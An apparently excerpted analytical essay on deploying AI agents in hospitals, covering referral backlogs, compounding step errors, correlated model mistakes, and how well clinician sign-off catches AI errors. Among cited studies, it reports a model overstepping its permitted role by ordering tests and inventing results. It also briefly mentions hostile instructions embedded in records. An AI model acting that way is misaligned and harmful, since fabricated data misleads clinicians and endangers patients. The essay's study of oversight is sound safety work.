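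These results are much better than the HealthAdminBench scores, but they measure something else. In the published example, the agent drafted a message about a child's ibuprofen dose and left it unsent for a clinician to review. A reviewer can rate such a draft as safe without knowing whether the agent could have sent a referral to the right clinic with the right documents attached. The strict completion scores measure that ability more directly, although they come from older or smaller models.

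### When referrals become cheap to write

A doctor who has to spend ten minutes on a referral letter has a reason to consider whether the patient needs the referral. If an agent drafts the letter in seconds, she may refer more patients, but the kidney clinic will have no more specialists to see them.

The number of recorded referrals can depend heavily on how easy they are to make. *Improving Referral and Continuity of Care Through Structured Outpatient Disposition Planning* describes a hospital that introduced a simpler electronic route between its clinics. Documented referrals rose from an average of 1.17 a week to 853.2. Staff had hardly used the old route, so most of the rise probably came from referrals that clinics had previously arranged in other ways. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how much demand would grow if an agent wrote the letters. There seems to be no published study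 of AI-written referrals and waiting times.

A simple calculation shows what could happen. Suppose a kidney clinic has 50 new appointments a week and receives 48 referrals, of which 5 are urgent. It sees the urgent patients first and has 45 appointments for the other 43, so no backlog builds up. Then agents make referrals easier, and the total rises by a quarter to 60, all of the increase being routine. The clinic now has 45 appointments for 55 routine patients, and the extra wait after a given number of weeks is:

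extra wait = weeks × (routine referrals − routine appointments) ÷ routine appointments

After 26 weeks, 260 patients are in the backlog and a new routine patient waits an extra 5.8 weeks.

The rise in referrals would not affect the five urgent patients if triage were perfect, but it makes triage mistakes more harmful. If the clinic wrongly labels one of the five as routine each week, that patient now faces a delay of nearly six weeks, and the delay keeps growing. Before the rise, the patient would still have been seen quickly, because routine waits were short. Mistakes may also become more common, since the staff who sort referrals have more letters to read. And if agents mark borderline cases as urgent as a precaution, the patients who really are urgent will have to compete with them for the earliest appointments.

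Extra referrals can still be worthwhile if they include patients doctors would otherwise have missed. The clinic in the example could also stop the backlog from growing by answering ten referrals a week as e-consults, as long as each takes less of a specialist's time than an appointment. To learn whether an agent is helping, the hospital should track how long patients who turned out to be urgent waited, including those the clinic first labelled routine.

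### When one agent writes and another sorts

Clinics that receive more referral letters than their staff can read will be tempted to have an agent sort them. If the hospital's agent wrote the man's letter and the clinic's agent sorted it, the specialist who finally sees him might be the first clinician to consider his urine test.

The triage agent cannot consider a fact that the letter leaves out. It might notice that a kidney referral should include a urine result, but if it is built on the same model as the agent that wrote the letter, it may well judge the letter complete too, and their agreement would then add little assurance. There is also reason to doubt that a second agent would object, since the agents that reviewed blood culture orders at Stanford approved many that a clinician had judged inappropriate.

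If a hospital tunes its writing agent to get more referrals accepted, the agent may favour whatever wording the triage agent ranks as urgent. Patients from hospitals that describe urgency accurately would then wait longer, which would push those hospitals to tune their agents the same way. Patients may also use their own agents. In *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, Bruce (2026) reports that Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer thinks health systems will have to block such agents or build their own.

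Two agents can also fail by acting too quickly. If the triage agent returns a referral because a test is missing, the writing agent can resubmit it within seconds, perhaps with the wrong test attached. Without a limit on attempts, this could go on all night without bringing the patient closer to an appointment. The hospital should send a referral to a person after its second rejection. Where the clinic can see the patient's record, its agent should look up the key results there instead of relying on the letter. A nurse should regularly read a random sample of the referrals the agent ranked as routine.

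## How errors pass from one step to the next

An agent can be good at every kind of step in a task and still fail the task most of the time. A simple model shows why. Suppose a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p regardless of how the others went, and one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of completing it is then:

pⁿ

PhysicianBench tasks took 27 tool calls on average, and GPT-5.5 averaged about 42.

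| Success per step | 5 steps | 27 steps | 42 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 25% | 12% |
| 98% | 90% | 58% | 43% |
| 99% | 95% | 76% | 66% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 95% | 92% |

An agent that makes one mistake in 50 calls would complete 58% of 27-step tasks. To complete 95% of them, it could make only about one mistake in 500 calls.

The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because agents can recover from some mistakes, for example by repeating a search that found nothing. Extra steps can also prevent errors, as GPT-5.5's more thorough searches did. But an early mistake makes later ones more likely. Liu and colleagues traced the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found that most faults in the written notes came from errors earlier in the same run.

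### Failures cluster in certain cases

Repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent either. On PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 tended to either succeed repeatedly or fail repeatedly at a given task. If every attempt at every task had an independent 46.3% chance of success, it would have failed about 15% of tasks all three times (0.537³), but it failed about 43%.

Retrying therefore helps much less than the simple model predicts. With two more attempts, the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 46% to 57%, rather than to the predicted 85%. That gain is useful only if somebody can tell which of the three attempts was right.

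Clustering would help if a hospital could identify the hard cases in advance and give them to people, but the type of task is a poor guide to which cases are hard. GPT-5.5's success rate ranged only from 40.7% for treatment planning to 54.9% for investigating a problem and assessing its risk, so each type contains many hard tasks and many easier ones.

### Why a second model may repeat the mistake

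In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer each of 200 written radiology questions up to 20 times, and used each model's most common answer as its final one. A radiologist had marked wrong answers as high-risk if they could seriously harm a patient. Without reference material, this voting raised average accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0% and lowered high-risk errors from 9.4% to 9.1%.

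Voting between different models did no better. The researchers formed four groups of three models, and on average a group's majority answer was less accurate than its best member's. Without reference material, all three models in a group chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions. If three models each missed 20% of questions independently, all three would be wrong on only 0.8%.

High-risk errors were especially concentrated on certain questions. On the 15 questions with the most high-risk errors, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models in the study chose a harmful answer. A hospital can't reliably catch these errors by asking a model again and checking whether its answer changes, because models repeated high-risk errors almost as consistently as correct answers. On a scale where 100 means the same answer every time, models averaged 87.8 on high-risk errors and 94.9 on correct answers.

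These were all models that a hospital can run on its own computers, and a multiple-choice question gives every model the same plausible wrong answers, so the exact rates may not carry over to agents. But the pattern appears elsewhere. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. Better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

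Some evidence also comes from real scans. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven AI products on 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic, that doctors had chosen because they expected the cases to mislead a model. On one hip X-ray, all seven products missed a second fracture. In 11 of the 32 cases, all seven products failed. If they had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened in about six cases, so the overlap exceeds chance by about five cases.

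A clinician may be a more independent check than another model. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which models' errors differed more from humans' errors than from other models' errors. But the order in which the clinician and the model answer matters. In a sample of 58 cases from a randomised trial, the model's list included all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model answered second, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. Some of the repeated diagnoses were presumably correct, but agreement from a checker that has already seen the first answer is weak evidence that the answer is right.

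If a hospital uses a second model to check the first, the second model should work from the original results and produce its own conclusion before it receives the first model's note. A fixed rule is better than a second model for checks it can perform, such as matching patient numbers, because it doesn't share the first model's errors of interpretation.

### A system built from the best parts

Hospitals often buy software one component at a time and compare products on how well each does its own job. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether choosing components this way works for diagnosis. The study used 2,400 real emergency cases from a Boston hospital. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or inflamed pouches in the bowel wall. The researchers divided the work into three jobs: choosing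 examinations and tests, labelling each laboratory value as high, normal or low, and ranking the possible diagnoses.

The researchers set aside 20 cases for preparation, ran eight models on half of the rest, and picked the best model for each task. GPT-4o chose tests most efficiently, GPT-4.1 labelled the most laboratory values correctly (85.4%), and Gemini 2.0 Flash made the most correct diagnoses (78.0%). The researchers then used the other 1,190 cases to compare a team of these three models with 25 other teams and with each of the eight models working alone.

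| | Team of winners | Most accurate team |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses tests | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Labels results | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Diagnoses | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
| Correct diagnoses | 67.7% | 77.4% |
| Cases with invented test results | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The team of winners was more accurate than only 2 of the 25 other teams and 1 of the 8 single models. The most accurate team included two models from the team of winners, with their main jobs swapped.

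Part of the trouble came from how the researchers defined the best model for choosing tests. They calculated an efficiency score by dividing the share of guideline-recommended categories a model covered by the number of tests it ordered, which rewards stopping early. In 84 cases, GPT-4o stopped before it had collected essential information, often a scan for a patient with pancreatitis. Gemini then tried to order tests itself, which its role did not permit, and made up the results. GPT-4o had the highest efficiency score, but across all the systems that score had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06).

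Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini invented results in 165 cases, about twice the 84 in which information was missing. Bedi and colleagues suggest that models from different developers format and interpret information in ways that aren't fully compatible. Teams of three different models had lower median accuracy, but there were only six such teams, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The workflow also ran in one direction, so the diagnosing model had no permitted way to send a case back for a missing scan, though a hospital could add one fairly easily.

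The study used old models and cases from one hospital, and current models may invent results far less often. It is still good evidence that component scores can't replace a test of the whole system, since choosing a team by those scores would have meant choosing one of the worst.

Scoring only the final answer gives credit for correct verdicts reached through prohibited shortcuts, which may work on the test cases but fail on later patients. When Chatrath and colleagues rescored their 16 chart-reading systems without that credit, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the ranking changed.

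### How a misreading becomes a fact

Errors can also persist after the task that produced them, because agents write to the record that other agents and clinicians later read. Suppose the man with pneumonia is too ill to stand, so a radiographer X-rays him in bed with a portable machine. X-rays taken this way tend to make the heart look larger than it is. An imaging model flags an enlarged heart with a score of 0.61, just above its threshold, and later entries in his record repeat the finding.

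| Where it appears | What it says | What the reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging model's output | "Enlarged heart, 0.61" | That he was X-rayed in bed |
| Ward note | "X-ray shows an enlarged heart" | That a model said so, and how narrowly |
| Discharge summary | "Enlarged heart, likely heart failure" | That nobody has examined his heart further |
| Draft order | A diuretic for "known heart failure" | That the diagnosis was only a guess |
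| Kidney referral | "Background of heart failure" | Any sign that the diagnosis is in doubt |

Heart failure can reduce kidney function, so the kidney clinic now has an explanation for his results and less reason to look for another. The diuretic, a drug that makes the body pass more water, may reduce his kidney function further, and the next reader could take that as a sign that his heart is worsening. An agent that searches his chart for evidence of heart failure will find it in four documents, all based on one borderline score.

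Experiments support several links in this chain. The work on falsified findings showed that agents often accept false results from imaging tools. False text can also distort how a model reads a later scan. Sharma and colleagues designed one case so that the written history contradicted the X-ray. All seven products chose the right answer, but three had either misread the X-ray to fit the history or failed to analyse it independently. In the radiology study by Wind and colleagues, models did very well when they received a clinician's correct explanation with each question. Adding one distracting sentence to the explanation lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points but raised the rate of high-risk errors by about a third, from 2.6% to 3.5%.

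The last link, in which a later agent relies on an earlier agent's note, is harder to study with current benchmarks. In PhysicianBench, Liu and colleagues start each task with a fresh copy of the record and delete that copy afterwards. As a result, no other agent read the note in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly diagnosed Addison's disease, whereas in a hospital the note would have stayed in the chart.

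The most useful safeguard is to keep each finding linked to its source. An entry based on an imaging model should name the model, give the score and link to the image, and an agent should open that source before it drafts an order that depends on it. If a radiologist later decides that a heart the model flagged as abnormal is normal, software can use the same links to find the summary, order and referral that relied on the mistake. A document can also contain hostile instructions to an agent, and restricting what the agent may do limits the damage if it follows them.

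### What happened when orders moved onto computers

Hospitals faced a similar problem when they replaced handwritten orders with order-entry software. The software made orders legible and complete, and most studies found that it reduced medication errors, but it also created new ones. In *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) identified 22 ways in which the software made medication errors more likely. They surveyed 261 junior doctors at an American teaching hospital, and also interviewed and observed staff.

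Many of these risks arose even though each part worked as designed. For example, the software correctly displayed the doses the pharmacy had in stock, but doctors mistook them for recommended doses. It also spread a patient's medicines over several screens, so a doctor could easily miss one. The study covered one product at one hospital and counted risks rather than injured patients. But *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, a later analysis of 2,522 medication errors, found that orders still commonly failed to reach the right place, specified the wrong dose or duplicated an existing order.

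A children's hospital in Pittsburgh introduced order-entry software on all its wards and units in six days. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) studied 1,942 children transferred there from other hospitals. Of those who arrived in the 13 months before the change, 2.80% died (39 of 1,394), compared with 6.57% (36 of 548) in the five months afterwards. After adjusting for other factors, they found that the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the change.

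In an interview published as *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006), Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, blamed delays in treatment. An order that had taken seconds by hand could need 10 to 20 clicks. While a pharmacist was working on one order, the doctor could not enter another. Nurses used to prepare urgent drugs straight from a cabinet near the bedside, but now they had to wait for the order to go through the computer. The software could therefore have harmed children who needed drugs within minutes, even if it prevented some prescribing errors.

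A comparison of two periods at one hospital can't prove that the software caused the deaths, and five months is too short to rule out a seasonal effect. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg (2006), in *Computerized provider order entry implementation*, found no change in mortality over 13 months with the same software in another hospital's intensive care unit for children. Before installing it, that hospital's leaders worked with Pittsburgh's to learn what had gone wrong there. They set up standard groups of orders to save time, kept an emergency route for getting drugs outside the software, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face.

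Deaths fell by 20% at a children's hospital in California after a similar change, although Friedman (2010) notes that other improvements in care may have contributed. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* found no significant change in mortality within a year among critically ill patients older than 12.

Results vary so much that a hospital installing an ordering agent can't rely on another hospital's experience with the same product. It needs to measure delays as well as errors, since an agent could draft more accurate orders and still slow down urgent treatment. In Pittsburgh, measuring the time from a doctor's decision to the first dose would probably have revealed the problem within days, long before there were enough deaths to compare.

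## What a clinician's sign-off catches

A hospital that lets an agent draft orders usually relies on a clinician's sign-off to stop the wrong ones. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that relying on sign-off assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. Guidance on clinical AI regularly calls for human oversight, but as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* points out, it rarely explains how to tell whether oversight is working.

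A hospital can find out by treating sign-off like a laboratory test, one that detects some wrong drafts and misses others. If e is the share of drafts that are wrong, and the catch rate c is the share of those that the reviewer stops or corrects, then the share of drafts that reach patients as wrong orders is:

e × (1 − c)

### A better agent and a less attentive reviewer

Suppose an agent drafts 500 orders a day and 4% of them are wrong. A new model then cuts the error rate to 1%. The reviewer, who now rarely sees a mistake, reads the drafts less carefully and catches a fifth of the errors instead of half.

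| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts per day | 20 | 5 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 20% |
| Errors the reviewer removes | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong orders that reach patients | 10 | 4 |

The new model is still an improvement, since 4 wrong orders a day reach patients instead of 10. But a hospital that expected its reviewers to keep catching half would have predicted 2.5. Review also removes far fewer errors than before. If each draft takes 30 seconds to check, clinicians spend more than four hours a day on review and catch one error.

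The hospital can't tell from the number of corrections whether its agent has improved. Corrections fell from 10 a day to 1 here, but they would have fallen just as far if the agent had kept making 20 errors a day and the reviewer had started catching only 5% of them. In that case, 19 wrong orders a day would reach patients.

To estimate what share of errors clinicians catch at sign-off, a hospital has to recheck a random sample of signed orders. Suppose clinicians correct 10 of an agent's 500 draft orders and sign the other 490 unchanged, and a second clinician finds 2 errors in a sample of 100 signed orders. About 10 of the 490 are probably wrong, so the clinicians caught about half of the errors. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate, so the hospital would need to recheck several hundred.

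The catch rates in this example are invented, and the formula is simplified. It counts a slightly late blood test the same as a tenfold overdose, and it ignores tests that the agent should have drafted but didn't. It also assumes that reviewers never introduce errors into correct drafts. If the reviewer wrongly changed 1 in 100 of the new model's 495 correct drafts, review would add about five errors a day and remove only one.

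### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues measured how well physicians resist an AI model's errors by planting some in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, along with recommendations from GPT-4o that the physicians could consult or ignore. Half of the physicians received the model's normal recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

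The physicians with normal recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases. Those with the flawed set scored 73.3%, and their first choice was correct in 76.1% of cases. If first-choice accuracy was unaffected in the three cases without errors, it must have fallen to about 62% in the three with them.

All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and critically evaluating their output, so training alone didn't protect them. They could also ignore the model, although about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial is small, and diagnosing a written case differs from approving an order. Still, half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong, which should have made the physicians more suspicious than a good agent would.

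An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, comes closer to measuring how often clinicians catch an AI's errors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

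Reviewers do much better on some other tasks.

| What they reviewed | How often they corrected or resisted the error |
|---|---|
| Notes produced by speech recognition | About 88% |
| An emergency discharge note describing a splint that nobody had applied | 5 of 6 physicians |
| Mammograms with a wrong suggestion, very experienced readers | 45.5% |
| Mammograms with a wrong suggestion, inexperienced readers | 19.8% |

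*For the record*, a review of dictation tools, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a single invented item, which the least experienced physician left in.

These studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but the pattern makes sense. A doctor reading a note of her own consultation can compare it with what she remembers, and a splint is either there or not. A radiologist looking at a subtle shadow has nothing as definite to check the suggestion against. According to another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify.

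One order can contain both kinds of error. If an agent drafts an antibiotic order for the man with pneumonia and writes grams instead of milligrams, the ward doctor will probably notice, because she prescribes the drug every week. If the agent calculated the dose from last month's kidney result, the dose will look normal, and she will catch the mistake only if she checks the date of that result. She is even less likely to notice a missing order, and *For the record* makes the same point about omissions in notes.

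Some evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared an assessment before the patient saw a specialist. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of physicians who had received these assessments from those of physicians who hadn't, and it did little better than chance. So the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's conclusions wholesale. But the test could not show whether physicians caught the chatbot's occasional mistakes, and physicians who barely read the assessments would have produced the same result.

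### What doctors do with medication alerts

Like sign-off, drug-interaction warnings depend on a busy person reading a screen, and hospitals have used them for decades. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the record system displays a warning, which she can accept or override. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%.

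At one academic hospital described in the same article, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians accepted these more readily. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes the danger that overriding insignificant alerts becomes a habit and doctors click past the rare one that could have prevented harm.

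An override isn't necessarily a mistake, though. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied a warning for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode it in 37% of 2,361 instances. They overrode it 60% of the time when the patient had taken this type of painkiller before, and 4% of the time otherwise. Many doctors may have reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated the drug could take it again.

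A doctor's stated reason for overriding an alert can also be sensible without showing that the override was right. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 59.6% of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The most common reason they selected was that they would repeat the measurement, but the alert log can't show whether they did.

Approving a draft is a different task from dismissing a warning, so the 87% figure doesn't measure the share of wrong drafts that doctors will sign. But the conditions that produce the habit are similar. If 1% of an agent's drafts are wrong, 99 out of 100 reviews will find nothing, a lower yield than the alerts the academic hospital withdrew.

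### Three studies of one tool in Kenya

Penda Health's clinics provide the best evidence from live care. Most of their patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, comments on the clinician's notes and doesn't draft orders. Studies of it under different arrangements have had very different results.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined the first version, which clinicians used by clicking a button. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from mid-2024 and compared the notes before and after GPT-4o gave its advice. The advice included an actively harmful recommendation in 115 records (7.8%). Clinicians ignored 48 of these recommendations, partly adopted 42 and fully adopted 25. They caught 42% of the harmful recommendations,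 or 78% if partial adoption counts as a catch.

Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the records. Often there was nothing to fix, but in 362 records the clinician kept a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the model. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice and only 22% of the beneficial advice.

That contrast probably overstates how easily the model misled people. The team later audited the 37 most serious cases and found that many were judgement calls. In most of them, the model had failed to correct something, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician "adopts" that sort of advice by doing nothing. Part of the 58% therefore reflects mistakes that the clinician and the model shared, which a sign-off can't catch. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

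Penda then redesigned the tool to check notes automatically as the clinician writes them and display a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but she can leave her plan unchanged. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this version on nearly 40,000 visits. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool and ran it invisibly for the others. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to then rated a sample of 5,666 visits.

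At first, the warnings had little effect: clinicians who could see them finished 35 to 40% of visits with a red signal unresolved, about the same as colleagues who couldn't. Penda then made the tool faster, got respected colleagues to coach the others, and told each clinician how their rate compared with everyone else's. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red signal fell to about 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the warnings.

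| Reduction in errors with the tool | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first-month figures are compatible with no effect. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so the improvement probably came from the faster software and the coaching, although clinicians also had more time to get used to the tool. Staff from Penda and OpenAI ran the study, and OpenAI paid for it. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, so the ratings were imprecise.

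Fewer recorded errors may not mean healthier patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested an AI decision support tool in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans.

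The trial also shows how clinicians handled red signals when nobody offered them incentives to respond. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these signals and judged 91.8% of the advice safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Since so little of the advice was bad, most of the unjustified decisions must have involved good advice that the clinician didn't fully follow.

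A clinician can accept bad output, which is automation bias, or reject good output. Training staff to be suspicious may reduce the first mistake and increase the second. For an agent that drafts orders, rejecting good output would mean deleting a test that the patient needed.

### How to make review catch more

In the redesigned tool at Penda, the clinician wrote her own plan before the model checked it. This order protects her judgement, because she can't anchor on an answer she hasn't seen. General advice to think twice is a weaker safeguard. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial in which training medical students in "cognitive forcing", a method for questioning one's first impression, did not reduce diagnostic errors.

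Asking a doctor to write every order before she sees the agent's draft would defeat the purpose of having an agent. A hospital could require this step only for dangerous drugs. For potassium supplements, the doctor could enter the dose she expects before seeing the draft, and the software could then highlight any difference.

For other orders, the sign-off screen should make checking easy. Next to the antibiotic dose, it should show the patient's allergies and the kidney result the agent used, with its date, all taken directly from the record. An explanation written by the model is less useful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

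A warning about the advice itself may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with much the same design as Qazi's. In it, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other models, and scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. It may also overstate the traffic light's benefit, since other models may spot planted errors more easily than the real mistakes that models tend to share.

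Wrong-patient errors have a more specific remedy. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman et al., 2013) reports a randomised trial of two prompts at a New York hospital system. The trial measured errors by counting orders that a clinician cancelled within minutes and then placed for a different patient. Having clinicians confirm the patient's identity in a window reduced these events by about 16%. Having them type the patient's initials, sex and age reduced them by about 40%, presumably because typing these details makes clinicians think about who the patient is.

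When an agent drafts an order, the doctor may not have chosen the patient. If she opens the draft from a queue and copies the initials from the top of the screen, she hasn't verified that the order is for the right patient. The identity check works better if she has to type the details of the patient she has in mind before the draft appears. At seven seconds per order, a hospital with 500 orders a day would spend about an hour a day on the check, so it may make sense to group each patient's drafts and ask once.

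Volume matters because careful review is slow. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that pace, 500 drafts would take 37.5 hours. A single order is much shorter than a note, but a hospital should measure how long proper review takes and give reviewers that much time. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 German doctors and nurses for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. The interviewees expected agents to redistribute work, not simply remove it, with more time spent on monitoring and checking. If a hospital has already cut staff because of the agent's expected savings, reviewers will have to read less.

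A hospital can also plant errors in the drafts awaiting sign-off. Airports test baggage screeners this way, occasionally inserting the image of a weapon into the scan of an ordinary bag. Planted errors measure the catch rate directly, and they may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. If reviewers catch 25 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 37% and 63%.

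The errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble the agent's real ones, including plausible doses based on old test results, or the measured catch rate will be too high. The software must also block a planted order even if somebody signs it. Until the hospital has tested that block thoroughly, it should plant errors only in the charts of fictitious patients, even though some reviewers will recognise the charts as fake.

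### Clinicians make mistakes without an agent too

Supporters of these systems can reply that an imperfect review is still better than a tired doctor writing orders alone. The records from Penda give this argument some support. Before the model gave advice, 37% of the clinicians' notes raised a safety concern, and in 9% the potential harm was severe or life-threatening. Those rates come from busy primary care clinics and can't be assumed to hold on a hospital ward, but they show why an agent shouldn't have to be perfect.

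A tired doctor at the end of a night shift is more likely to choose the wrong dose, but she is also more likely to miss a wrong dose in an agent's draft. If the agent's supporters cite fatigue as a cause of errors in doctors' orders, they must also account for it when doctors review drafts.

The comparison that settles the matter is between signed orders. If clinicians working without an agent get a share h of their orders wrong, the agent with review is safer when:

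e × (1 − c) < h

In the example at the start of this section, 2% of orders were wrong after review with the old model and 0.8% with the new one. Both versions would be an improvement if clinicians working alone got 3% wrong, but neither would be if they got 0.5% wrong. Comparing the agent's raw drafts with the clinicians' signed orders would be unfair to the agent, and comparing their benchmark scores would leave out review.

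A hospital could run this comparison by randomly assigning clinicians to work with or without the agent on similar patients, including at night. Assessors would judge the signed orders by how much harm they could cause and look for missing orders and delays, without knowing which orders began as an agent's draft. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), the 20 supervising doctors similarly edited and approved plans without knowing whether an AI system or a clinician had conducted the consultation. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient.

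A large hospital could run such a trial. To distinguish an error rate of 3% from one of 2%, it would need to assess about 3,800 orders in each group, and somewhat more because each clinician writes many of them. Showing a difference in deaths or hospital admissions would take far longer because they are rarer. Simulations based on the Penda trial suggested that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would require more than 100,000 patients.

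## The points where work passes between agent and people

Signing a draft is one of the points where work passes between an agent and a person. The table lists six others, roughly in the order they occur. The response times are illustrative, because each hospital has to set its own.

| Handoff | Who receives the work | What they must see | Time to respond | If nobody responds | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
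| A clinician sets a task | The agent | The patient, the aim, the limits and whom to call | At once | The clinician gets an error message and does the task herself | The agent works on the wrong question |
| Data are missing or contradictory | The clinician who set the task | The conflicting entries, their sources and what remains undone | Before any order that depends on them | The agent drafts nothing and calls the covering doctor | The agent picks one entry and doesn't mention the other |
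| A critical result returns | The doctor on duty | The value, the trend, the sample's quality and treatment so far | 10 minutes | A timer alerts the nurse in charge, then a senior doctor | The message goes to someone who has gone home |
| A referral arrives | The specialist on call, or the clinic's triage nurse | The question, the urgency and the decisive results | 30 minutes if urgent, three days if routine | The referring doctor gets a warning and phones | Each side assumes the other is acting |
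| A shift ends with results pending | The incoming doctor | Each pending test, its purpose and a plan for each likely result | Before the outgoing doctor leaves | The outgoing doctor remains responsible | Nobody expects the result |
| The agent or the record system fails | Ward staff | Which tasks are finished, unfinished or uncertain | At once | Staff switch to phone and paper | Staff take silence as good news |

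### A potassium result at 3 a.m.

Suppose the man with pneumonia has a potassium of 6.0 in the evening. The covering doctor stops his ramipril and gives him a treatment that moves potassium into his cells, an effect that can wear off within hours. She orders another blood test for 2:30 a.m. and asks an agent to watch for the result.

A clinician who wants an agent to call her about a patient's potassium should tell it to call if the result is 6.0 or above, or if no result has arrived by 3:15, and name someone else to call if she doesn't answer. If she only says "Call me if it's still high," the agent has to guess what counts as high. Without the 3:15 limit, a lost sample would give the agent no reason to call.

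An agent can also start on the wrong task when the chart gives the wrong reason for a visit. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE took histories from 100 patients before urgent care appointments in Boston. The researchers had to exclude two more patients during the conversation, one with a concern related to pregnancy and one with a mental health concern. In both cases, the chart's reason for the visit did not match what the patient wanted to discuss.

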